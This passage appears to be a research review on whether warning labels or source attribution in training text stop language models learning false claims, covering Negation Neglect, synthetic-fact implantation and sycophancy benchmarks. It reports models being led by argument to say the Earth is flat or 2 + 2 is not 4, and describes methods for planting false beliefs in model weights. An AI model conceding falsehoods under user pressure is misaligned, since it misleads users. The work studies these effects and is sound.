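
1. They fine-tuned the model on documents with repeated warnings. At the same time, they trained it on 150 open-ended questions with answers that denied the claim or didn't mention it. The answers came from the original model, so this part of the training pulled the model back towards what it would have said before.
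2. They removed the questions and continued with the documents alone.

During the first phase, the model learned to predict the documents while still answering that the eruption had not happened. Its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same loss it reached without the extra questions. In the second phase, the belief rate rose quickly, and it rose most for the most plausible claims.

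The equal losses show that a model can predict these documents without believing them, so the cross-entropy loss does not favour belief. Ordinary forgetting is also unlikely to explain the second phase, because a model that forgot the extra training should have returned to its original answers, which did not assert the claim. Something in the training on documents kept moving the model towards belief. Mayne and colleagues do not identify the cause of this bias.

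Penman suggests that the number of words may matter, because a short warning has far fewer prediction targets than the document it comes with. But repeating the warnings greatly increased the amount of warning text and hardly changed the result, which is evidence against a simple version of this idea.

Mayne and colleagues also ran a brief experiment that they left out of the paper. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and a whole document in the model's reply, and trained the model to predict only the reply. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all. Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt listing the false facts and telling the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer acted as if it believed them.

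In both cases the model could read the claim before it had to write about it, so it may have had little need to store the claim in its weights. A warning that the following text is false doesn't help in this way, because the model still has to learn what the text will claim. Neither experiment was designed to test this explanation, and in Slocum's the instruction to pretend may have mattered more.

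If the explanation is right, a model trained on "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" has to store the claim, because the words before it aren't enough to predict it. Attribution prevents the model from learning the claim as fact only if the model stores it as something the FAQ contains.

### Replications and attempted remedies

Penman, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment on the much smaller Qwen3-8B. He used the documents about Sheeran and the dentist and added two sets of his own, on which he trained the model for only 20 steps. He measured how often the model resisted the claim, for instance by identifying it as fictional, so, unlike with belief rates, higher figures are better.

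| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Own set 1 | Own set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "Redwood evaluation" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Warnings did not reliably help in Penman's experiment either. The last two rows show his proposed remedy, a set of small networks called Goggles, with documents that have no warnings. The networks change the weight updates while the model learns from the documents and are not used after training.

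To train the networks, Penman used a second copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher's prompt contained the document and explained that the content was fictional, so it answered questions about the document correctly. Penman then adjusted the networks until a model that learned the documents through them gave similar answers without seeing any explanation. In effect, the networks extend to training an ability the model already has when it reads a prompt.

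The version in the last row teaches the model that the documents are part of a safety evaluation by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model usually kept this source attribution. This shows that a model can learn a claim together with its source, even though the usual training does not achieve this with a written label. Penman has tested the method on only one small model, and each set of networks takes about 190 GPU-hours to train. The method also applies one description to every document, while a web-sized corpus has millions of sources.

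A simpler method also worked. Penman had the teacher answer questions about Sheeran and the dentist, and trained the model on those answers along with the documents. The model resisted the claims about Sheeran 95% of the time and those about the dentist 100% of the time. However, a developer needs new questions and answers for every subject.

### Labels on bad behaviour

Mayne and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that models should not respond in this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B picked up the bad behaviour at a similar rate to a model trained without the warnings, though some other models did not.

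This is puzzling because a similar technique often works. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits an unwanted behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this can make GPT-4.1 less likely to show the behaviour afterwards. A forum post, *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, argues that inoculation prompting and Negation Neglect pose the same problem. In both, developers want a model to learn something only under a certain condition, but the model often learns it unconditionally. The post acknowledges that the analogy doesn't explain why the instruction usually works fairly well and the warning usually fails.

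The two lines of research may be measuring different things. Studies of inoculation prompting often test whether training on one bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model worse in other ways. Negation Neglect concerns the trained claim itself. A model trained with an inoculation prompt might avoid becoming generally malicious and still get better at writing insecure code.

The post suggests also training on examples without the special instruction, in which the model behaves properly, to show it what to do when the condition is absent. LawZero's dataset has a similar contrast, with verified facts in one format and people's claims in another. Mayne and colleagues' main experiments included no comparable set of verified statements about Sheeran or Vesuvius.

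### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning on 10,000 documents about one invented event is very different from pretraining on web text, where such documents would be scattered among a vast number of others, many of which might contradict them. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to accept a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that blatant falsehoods required more. Narrow fine-tuning also has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real names from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts.

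Readers of *Negation Neglect* objected that if models ignored labels during pretraining, they would think Harry Potter was real. Mayne and colleagues replied that much other text discusses Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model doesn't have to rely on a label attached to the story. One of them recalled an unpublished test that supports this reply, in which half the documents stated a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence. The belief rate for the more outlandish claims ended near zero. Retracted scientific papers might provide a natural test, but other writing about them makes the evidence hard to interpret.

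This suggests that flat-Earth posts in an ordinary corpus are less dangerous than the 88.6% figure might imply, because so much other text contradicts them. Slocum and colleagues also found that how likely a model was to give the false answer before training was a good predictor of how well the training would work. An obscure error has little text contradicting it, and the model doesn't start out thinking it improbable. A warning label would be most useful for these claims, but labels have also worked worst on them.

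Another limitation is that the main experiments trained each model on only one claim, which may give it little opportunity to learn what a label means in general. Results from a single claim are also hard to interpret. In an informal follow-up described in *gabeorosan's shortform*, crediting a document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert reject it, at first seemed to lower belief much more than a plain denial did. Another user pointed out that the model might just have learned to disbelieve that one fact, and gabeorosan agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained most of the result.

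Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few documents with such labels to learn how to respond to them. If so, a developer could teach the skill during pretraining by including labelled documents about many facts, along with ordinary documents that describe the same facts as false. The researchers tried a small version of this and got mixed or negative results. This is evidence against an easy fix, but models might need many more examples than a small test provides to learn the skill.

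Some evidence suggests that models can learn to use markers that appear throughout their training. *It's All Training* (2026) describes four models trained from scratch on artificial text that marks claims as confident or uncertain. Three of them answered less accurately when their own reasoning contained mostly marks of uncertainty. In one, the accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.41. All four also made fewer factual claims in those cases. However, these markers express how sure the model is, and the experiment does not show that a marker can stop a model from learning a false claim.

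The fine-tuning method may also matter. Mayne and colleagues used low-rank updates, which train a small number of added weights and leave the model's original weights unchanged. Some readers wondered whether this changes a model's behaviour without properly changing its knowledge. Varying the size of the updates had little effect on the results, but the researchers did not retrain all the weights. They also think a lower learning rate, or spreading the documents through pretraining, could change the results.

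### The consequences for source attribution

The results are evidence against the simplest version of the proposal, in which a developer adds source labels to ordinary text and trains an ordinary language model on it. Even if a model understands a label in its prompt, the same kind of label in training text may not affect what it learns. In the earlier counting example, attribution lost nearly all its value if the model treated every attributed passage as though it had no source. Fine-tuned models behaved much as though the warnings were absent, although a belief rate does not directly measure how many passages a model treats this way.

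Slocum and colleagues' work also casts doubt on whether models would make good use of the names in such a dataset. They rewrote their documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody identifiable. The models believed the claims equally strongly in each case, whereas making good use of names would require trusting a space agency more than a flat-Earth forum. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

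The experiments do not test LawZero's format. The table uses the flat Earth example to compare that format with the two kinds of denial.

| Training text | Label and claim in one sentence? | Does "the Earth is flat" appear intact? | Result for similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The following is false. The Earth is flat." | No | Yes | Models usually learn the claim as true |
| "The Earth is not flat." | Yes | No | Models largely learn the denial |
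| "The Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is flat." | Yes | Yes | Not tested in these experiments |

Attribution is grammatically similar to the denials that worked, because it names the claimant in the same sentence as the claim. But like the warnings that failed, it leaves the false claim intact, so the model is still trained to write those exact words. The dentist example shows that even a denial can leave an association behind. These results don't show which similarity matters more, and LawZero would add a training objective that none of these experiments used.

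The distinction matters for how the conversion pipeline records sources. On this evidence, rewriting every sentence to include the claimant is safer than recording the author, venue and date once at the top of each web page and leaving the text below unchanged. The single header would be more convenient, but it closely resembles the labels that failed. Rewriting would make the dataset longer and require the pipeline to work out who is speaking in each sentence.

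## Experiments that give models source information during training

Mayne and colleagues' fine-tuned models treated a claim as true even when a label marked its source as unreliable. But in those experiments, using the label did not help the model predict anything outside the labelled document. Other researchers have built training sets in which source information is useful, for example for predicting a citation or the answer to a question. Models trained on these sets do learn from it, though less thoroughly than LawZero's proposal requires.

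For the proposal to work, a model must remember who said what, learn which sources are reliable, and keep an unreliable source's claims out of its own answers. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others. For example, a model could correctly name a forum as the source of "the Earth is flat" and still repeat the claim when a user asks about the Earth.

### Remembering where a fact came from

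In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to cite the document from which it had learned a fact. They made up 100,000 documents, each containing facts such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams" about two to four fictitious people. Each fact appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of each person's surname, for example "bro-goo-aus-joh".

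The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents with their identifiers inserted. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and to follow each answer with the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half. It could cite those documents correctly only if it had linked facts to identifiers during pretraining.

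The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it came after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. This was far above chance, although a program restricted the model to existing identifiers. When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of the document, the model cited new documents poorly. Khalifa and colleagues think a single identifier becomes linked to the document as a whole and not to each fact in it. One identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

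Repeating the identifier increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia articles. However, the model answered 88.8% of questions about the new documents correctly, compared with 80.9% after training without identifiers. Putting an identifier at the start of a document harmed both text prediction and answers, perhaps because the model learned a pattern in which an identifier comes before any fact. A source label at the top of a web page would be in the same position, which is another reason to name the claimant in every sentence.

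Citation also required several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying the facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. This is a concern for popular falsehoods, which appear in thousands of different documents. Khalifa and colleagues left facts with more than one source to future work, and their documents didn't contradict one another, so the model never had to discount a source. Penman's later Goggles did preserve a source along with a false claim, but only one source for every document.

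### Learning which sources are reliable

A model that remembers its sources still has to work out which of them to trust. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* tested whether a model can predict how truthful a source will be on a subject the source has not written about. The researchers used artificial arithmetic so that they could control every source:

1. They invented four operators and gave each one a true and a false meaning, chosen at random. For one operator, the true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and the false meaning subtraction, so that they give 1.
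2. Seven agents, A to G, wrote equations, and every equation began with the agent's name.
3. Agents A, B and C used all four operators. In one version of the data, A and B almost always used the true meanings and C almost always used the false ones. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap.
4. Agents D to G used only the first three operators. G was truthful about all of them and D about none, while E and F were in between.
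5. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on the equations. They then had it complete equations by D to G with the fourth operator.

When A and B were truthful about everything, the model continued G's equations using the true meaning of the fourth operator and D's using the false one. When no agent was consistently truthful, the model tended to continue G's equations with false answers. The researchers attribute this to G's resemblance to another agent, which was truthful about the operators they shared but not about the fourth.

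The researchers had assigned the meanings at random, so the model could not discover which were true. It could only learn that A and B agreed with each other and that G agreed with them. A group of websites that shared the same errors would form an equally clear persona. The method also works best when a truthful source is truthful about everything, but even a good teacher may believe the myth that people use only 10% of their brains.

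The model also retained the false answers. Simple classifiers trained on its activations could recover the true answer in 92 to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79 to 96%, whichever agent's name came first. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation in less than half of cases. The model seems to have computed both answers and used the agent's name to choose between them. That would be useful for reporting what different sources think, but the researchers did not test prompts without an agent's name.

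They also found signs of a truthful persona in Alpaca, a chat model. After fine-tuning on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions, it answered 58% of the remaining questions truthfully, up from 32%, according to human graders. The two sets of questions have no facts in common, so the training must have changed something more general. That could be a habit of speaking like a truthful source, or just a habit of saying "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, it improved only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

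A model can learn that a source is reliable, and not merely consistent, only if it has something to check the source against. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) provided such a check in *Taken out of context*, using two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unsourced descriptions, each of which matched one of the two sources. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews, then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots did.

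| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

The training data in this experiment resembles a small version of LawZero's dataset. Most claims have a named source, some statements have none, and the test questions are about subjects that have only attributed claims. A village bridge whose opening date appears only in attributed reports would present the same problem. Both sources described every chatbot, so counting claims would have produced a tie. The model gave the answer from the source that had been right about other chatbots.

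Berglund and colleagues' result is the most encouraging one for attribution with ordinary next-token prediction, but it is small. Claims from the less reliable source never outnumbered those from the more reliable one, so the experiment did not test the effect of repetition. The model also only had to recall what a chatbot did. Berglund and colleagues tried some experiments in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive.

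### Learning more from a reliable source

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's track record affects how much a model learns from its later claims (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*). They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions that said who an alias was (for example, that "xyz" was Cleopatra) and on questions and answers that gave facts about the same alias (for example, that xyz was a queen).

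Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second never did. In a second stage of training, the researchers gave the model definitions of new aliases, some with the first tag and others with the second, without questions and answers.

The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it was larger for questions that asked directly for an alias's real name. The researchers call this effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The model predicted the definitions equally well with either tag, so the difference was in how it used them afterwards.

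One possible explanation is that a definition with the reliable tag pushes the weights in a direction more similar to that of the matching questions and answers, so training on it would also improve the answers. The researchers found this similarity but don't know what produces it, and they consider the explanation incomplete.

A model that learns to trust a source can also absorb its mistakes more strongly. The researchers made the tags imperfect, so the reliable tag was sometimes attached to a wrong definition and the unreliable tag to a right one. When the tags were accurate for 95% of aliases, the model absorbed the reliable source's wrong definitions more than the unreliable source's right ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the wrong definitions. Models could likewise absorb a misconception more strongly when teachers and journalists repeat it.

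Several other results make it unclear how far the effect would extend to pretraining:

- On the direct questions, the model learned definitions with a completely new tag better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on everything at once.
- The effect became noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters. It weakened when each training step used more examples, though the models also got worse overall.
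- On the direct questions, the effect disappeared unless the alias came before the person's name and the name came last.

The model also seems to have kept little record of the source. Classifiers could not identify a definition's tag from the model's activations while it answered a question about the alias, but they could when the researchers put the alias before the tag. A failed classifier is only weak evidence that the information is missing, but Khalifa and colleagues' model also cited sources better when the identifier followed the fact. Models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. A dataset may therefore need sentences in both orders, such as "the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is flat, according to the Flat Earth Society", for a model to answer both what the society says and who says the Earth is flat.

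These results differ from those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models believed implanted claims equally strongly whether they were attributed to a famous institution or to no one in particular. In the tests by Krasheninnikov and colleagues and by Berglund and colleagues, the training text showed which source was right. Slocum's documents contained no such evidence, and the models apparently made little use of the reputations they had learned in pretraining. If this explains the difference, naming sources is not enough unless the dataset also contains many statements that confirm or contradict what those sources say.

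### Whether marking a source limits the harm

In one experiment, low-quality text did much less harm when a tag distinguished it from good text. The evidence about false text is weaker. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a series of controlled experiments, includes a study of how many facts a model can store. In that study, one eighth of the training text was useful biographies of fictitious people, which the model saw many times. The other seven eighths was junk biographies drawn from 100 million other fictitious people, most of whom never appeared twice. The table shows how much less the model stored about the people in the useful biographies than it did when it saw each of those biographies 100 times with no junk.

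| Repetitions of each useful fact | Fall without a tag | Fall with a tag on the useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | none |

The tag was a single special token at the start of each useful passage, similar to "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learned to prioritize the tagged text because its facts were repeated, although nothing in the training identified that text as better.

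The junk was useless but not false, and it contained nothing about the people in the useful biographies. It slowed the learning of the useful facts, though longer training made up most of the loss. The experiment did not test the harm a flat-Earth post does, which comes from contradicting other text. When the researchers replaced the junk with a few facts repeated many times, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without junk, even with no tag. So heavy repetition of a falsehood need not interfere with learning about other subjects, but this doesn't show whether a tag would protect a model from the falsehood itself.

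*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with real web pages. The researchers put the website's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average score on ten tests as a model trained the usual way on 50% more text.

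On TruthfulQA, one of those tests, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence that addresses protect against misconceptions, because training without them on more text, or on better-selected documents, brought the score to 37.8%, and the researchers trained only one model in each condition. They also did not measure what the models had learned from unreliable sites in particular.

An address in the prompt also affected the answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. The model had learned to associate different sources with different kinds of answers. Users would not normally supply an address, and without one the model scored 54.7%, close to the 4chan result. Scrambled addresses worked as well as real ones in training, which suggests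 that addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same site.

A model that always saw addresses in training did badly without them, and its score on one set of science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. Gao and colleagues fixed this with a final stage of training on documents without addresses, which helps the model use what it has learned when no source is present. This stage raises a difficulty for LawZero, because training on a source-attributed dataset has to carry knowledge from reliable claimants over to questions that mention no source without also carrying over false claims.

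*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) identifies another drawback. The researchers trained models on artificial text, generated by sets of grammatical rules, with and without information about each text placed at its start. Models trained with that information were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short extract. A model that always receives the source has less need to learn to recognise it from style. Such a model might be worse at telling what kind of author wrote an anonymous paragraph that a user pastes in from a conspiracy forum.

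The tests by Krasheninnikov and colleagues come closer to measuring the harm from false claims with a marked source. In the first stage of training, their model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition, even though the tag always indicated a false definition and the training text contained correct answers about the same aliases. The marked falsehoods did little harm, but the model did not ignore them completely.

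### A marker for statements to accept

In the experiment with marked facts described earlier, Sutradhar and Roger did the opposite and taught a model to accept any statement inside a special tag. The tag helped the model predict the document that followed. Acceptance of new false facts rose from 9% to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. They also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

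Some of this acceptance came from the model following the prompt. When the researchers excluded answers that cited the prompt as the source, the acceptance rate was about 54% after 100 facts and 76% after 4,000. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, accepted about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of the time did it do so without mentioning the prompt. The beliefs were also easier to overturn by challenging them than those of a model fine-tuned on a single fact.

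The number of different facts mattered more than the number of documents about each fact. In a smaller test with 40 facts, increasing the documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 28% to 32%. This fits the earlier suggestion that training on a single claim, as in the main Negation Neglect experiments, gives a model little chance to learn what a label means.

This result doesn't show that a model could also learn a marker for "somebody said this, so don't assume it is true", because Sutradhar and Roger included the tag in the prompt when they tested the model. A marker for doubtful claims has to affect the model's answers even when the prompt doesn't include it, since a user who asks about the shape of the Earth won't mention the forum in the training data where someone claimed it is flat.

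When the researchers trained on the documents alone, the model accepted the false facts in 56 to 77% of cases even with no tag in the prompt. They prevented this by adding ordinary questions with the original model's answers and by using a low learning rate. Training can therefore teach a model to accept a claim only when the tag is present, but here it relied on a model that had already learned the truth. Pretraining from scratch has no such model to provide the answers, so verified statements would have to replace them, and for many subjects there are few.

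Attempts to teach doubt directly have been less successful. Mayne and colleagues got mixed or negative results when they trained models on labelled documents about many facts, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags had a small effect. A plausible reason is that training on a document makes its claims more probable. A marker for acceptance works in the same direction, but with a marker for doubt, the model has to make the claim probable after the source's name and keep it improbable elsewhere.

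### A direct test of source attribution

To test LawZero's idea directly, researchers would train models on the same corpus with and without attribution, and vary how often the false claims appear. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Invent a few hundred facts, such as the year in which a village bridge opened, and a false version of each.
2. Add passages about them to an ordinary pretraining corpus. Keep the number of true passages fixed and vary the number of false ones from none to 1,000 per fact. Attribute the false passages to one claimant for some facts and to many for others.
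3. Prepare one version of the corpus with no attribution, one with the source at the top of each document, one with the claimant in every sentence, and one with the claimants' names shuffled at random.
4. Include the same verified, unattributed statements in every version, covering some of the invented facts but not all.
5. Train the same model from scratch on each version. Then ask when the bridge opened, ask questions that depend on the date without mentioning it, and ask what date each claimant gave.

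The version with shuffled names has the same wording and length as the properly attributed one, but its names carry no information about reliability. If training on it protected the model equally well, the benefit would come from the form of the sentences. The conversion would also have to cover the ordinary text in the corpus, because the invented facts would stand out if only they appeared in that format.

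Without attribution, the belief rate should rise with the dose, as it did for the false capitals. Attribution would succeed if the belief rate stayed low at every dose and the model could still report what each claimant said.

The experiment would not need a frontier model. With 200 facts, 1,000 false passages per fact and 100 tokens per passage, the false text would total 20 million tokens, about 0.01% of the 160 billion on which Gao and colleagues trained their main models. Converting the remaining text would probably be the larger expense. Testing LawZero's full design would also require models trained toward a posterior, so a failure with next-token prediction would be evidence only against the simpler version.

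The studies that marked individual facts or claims each cover part of this design.

| Study | Did the training text include false claims? | Did the test ask about claims without naming a source? | Did the test ask who said what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Berglund and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
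| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these studies varied the number of copies of a false claim. Only Khalifa and colleagues compared the same corpus with and without source information, and their corpus contained no false claims. LawZero has not reported a test that combines these elements, though another group may have run one. Berglund and colleagues' experiment would be the easiest to extend. Researchers could give BusinessNews a hundred times as many descriptions of each chatbot as TechNews, keep TechNews more accurate, and check which source the model's answers match.

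## What released models do with widely repeated falsehoods

Developers train released models on far more text than the controlled experiments used, and that text contains both real misconceptions and rebuttals of them. But few developers disclose the text, and nearly all of them post-train their models. A released model's answer to a question about the shape of the Earth therefore has several possible causes.

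### The flat Earth

The flat-Earth conversations in the first section came from a larger study by Sokol and colleagues. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, all made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They tried to talk each model out of five well-established claims, including that the Earth is round. Once a model had firmly rejected the false alternative, the researchers applied four kinds of pressure.

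| Pressure | What the researchers argued |
|---|---|
| Relational | A friend would trust the user over anonymous training texts. |
| Epistemic | The model only repeats training data that it cannot check. |
| Concession exploitation | It has admitted uncertainty about one claim, so it must treat this one the same way. |
| Meta-argumentative | It always concedes the argument and then avoids the conclusion. |

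All eight October models gave way under relational pressure alone. In one conversation, GPT-4o said that the Earth is flat and that ships fade into the haze instead of dipping below the horizon. The February models all gave way too, but some, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, withstood the early stages. They gave way only after the researchers had persuaded them that they could not verify their own reasoning and, in the most resistant cases, had also criticised their way of arguing.

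This result sounds worse than it is, because a model counted as giving way even if it only suspended judgment, and one lapse in five runs was enough. The researchers also changed tactics when a model resisted, which made it more likely to give way eventually. Their paper is inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped at the first lapse, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how well a model resisted.

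The firm rejections at the start are weak evidence of what pretraining alone taught the models, because assistant training and articles debunking the flat Earth probably both contributed. Some developers also train models to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users regardless of the facts. Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI reports doing this for GPT-5, but they do not claim to know which stage of training produced the resistance they saw. To find out, researchers would have to ask a base model and the assistant made from it the same questions.

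The later reversals are equally poor evidence that flat-Earth posts had taught the models a falsehood. The same methods led some models to abandon 2 + 2 = 4 and others to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, some after relatively few turns. Hardly anyone seriously disputes the sum or calls Barcelona the capital, so repetition in the training text is an unlikely explanation, and the models seem to have been responding to the conversation instead.

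### Correcting a user's misconception

Few users argue with a chatbot for 20 turns, and *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested single questions instead. It gave 17 models 580 prompts in English, French and Spanish. The claims came mainly from Wikipedia's coverage of subjects such as conspiracy theories, alternative medicine and urban legends. The prompts were worded to sound unsure ("Could it be true that..."), confident ("Many people seem to agree that...") or very confident ("I firmly believe that..."). A model passed if it rejected the claim or expressed uncertainty, as judged by a majority vote of three other language models.

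In 10 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2, a confident tone in the question significantly reduced the rate of successful debunking, by up to 15%. There was no significant effect in the three Claude models, the three Llama models or Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of those Claude models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Sokol and colleagues nevertheless got to say that the Earth is flat in a long argument.

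The wording "Many people seem to agree that" appeals to a claim's popularity, so the prompt itself suggests that the claim is widely repeated. Le Jeune and colleagues combined those prompts with the "I firmly believe" prompts when they tested for significance, so the result doesn't show whether popularity or the user's own certainty had more influence.

A separate test used questions about stories from satirical websites and misleading forum posts. Telling the models to answer briefly significantly affected 11 of the 17 and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. A wrong answer named Italy and credited the story to *Le Monde*. The source was wrong too, so naming it did not make the answer any safer. The test cannot show whether a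 model had read the satire in training or made up an answer to fit a leading question.

Later results are mixed. A second version of Phare added reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Giskard (2025), the company behind the benchmark, reported that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. But Hugging Face's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* reports that more capable models resist misinformation better. Both findings could be true if larger models do better than smaller ones of the same generation while the best models have stopped improving.

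*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines what models do when the user isn't asking whether a claim is true. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. They turned wrong answers from multiple-choice exams into statements. In some prompts, a student mentioned the statement and asked for study materials, and in others, a professor asked for academic papers about it.

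The models pushed back on the error in 65.3% of their replies to these requests. In 29.4% of replies, they mixed pushback with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first. A study with 300 people suggested that such mixed replies may fail to correct a reader's belief. A test that only checks whether a reply contains a correction would therefore overstate how much the reply helps.

The models also pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. Trusting a textbook over a friend is normally sensible, but here using information about the source made the models more likely to leave an error unchallenged. Wrong exam answers are not necessarily popular misconceptions, though, so these figures don't show how models handle claims that appear often in their training text.

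### Acknowledging that someone believes a falsehood

When a question asks whether someone believes a claim, correcting the claim doesn't answer it. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Belief in the Machine* using KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Some questions ask whether a statement is true, while others state a person's belief and ask whether the person holds it, as in the earlier example of a user who believes that the Earth is flat.

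James Zou, one of the researchers, gave a more natural example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. Zou said the model will not acknowledge the belief and will explain that it is a myth. The explanation is true but doesn't answer the question. A doctor or teacher often needs to know exactly what someone wrongly believes before they can help.

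The researchers later tested 24 models. The table shows how much worse the models did at acknowledging false beliefs than true ones. The results come from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the journal version of the study.

| Models | "I believe that..." | "Mary believes that..." |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
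| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost no trouble with other people's false beliefs but a lot of trouble with the user's. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, since the same models judged true and false statements correctly about 91% of the time. One possible explanation is that assistant training rewards models for correcting users, so they correct a user's mistake even when not asked to.

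Later work supports the idea that the models are answering the wrong question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* tested 10 models with openly available weights on KaBLE's first-person questions and varied the verb. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", where models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

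They then added an instruction that required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows how often the models correctly acknowledged what users said about false claims.

| User's wording | Fact-checking required | No instruction | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 37.2% | 48.3% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 25.0% | 33.4% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 36.0% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
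| "I seriously doubt" | 61.2% | 69.1% | 80.6% |

A single instruction removed much of the problem, so the models must already have had at least some of the ability. However, the correct answer to every one of these questions is yes, so part of the gain could come from the instruction making models more agreeable. The reasoning traces provide separate evidence that the models had some of the ability. On false claims, models that checked the facts in their reasoning were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

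A model that corrected every false claim would do well on Phare's debunking questions and badly on KaBLE. A good reply to Zou's question would acknowledge that the user believes the figure is 10% and add that the figure is a myth.

The 1.6% gap for third-person beliefs is encouraging for attributed reports, but the task is easy because the prompt states who believes what. Models do worse when they have to infer a false belief, for instance from a story in which someone moves an object while another character is away. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that models are somewhat sensitive to what characters believe, but do worse than people and often fail after small changes to the story. Neither kind of test shows whether a model remembers from training who makes a claim, which is what a source-attributed dataset is supposed to teach.

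### A phrase that came from a scanning error

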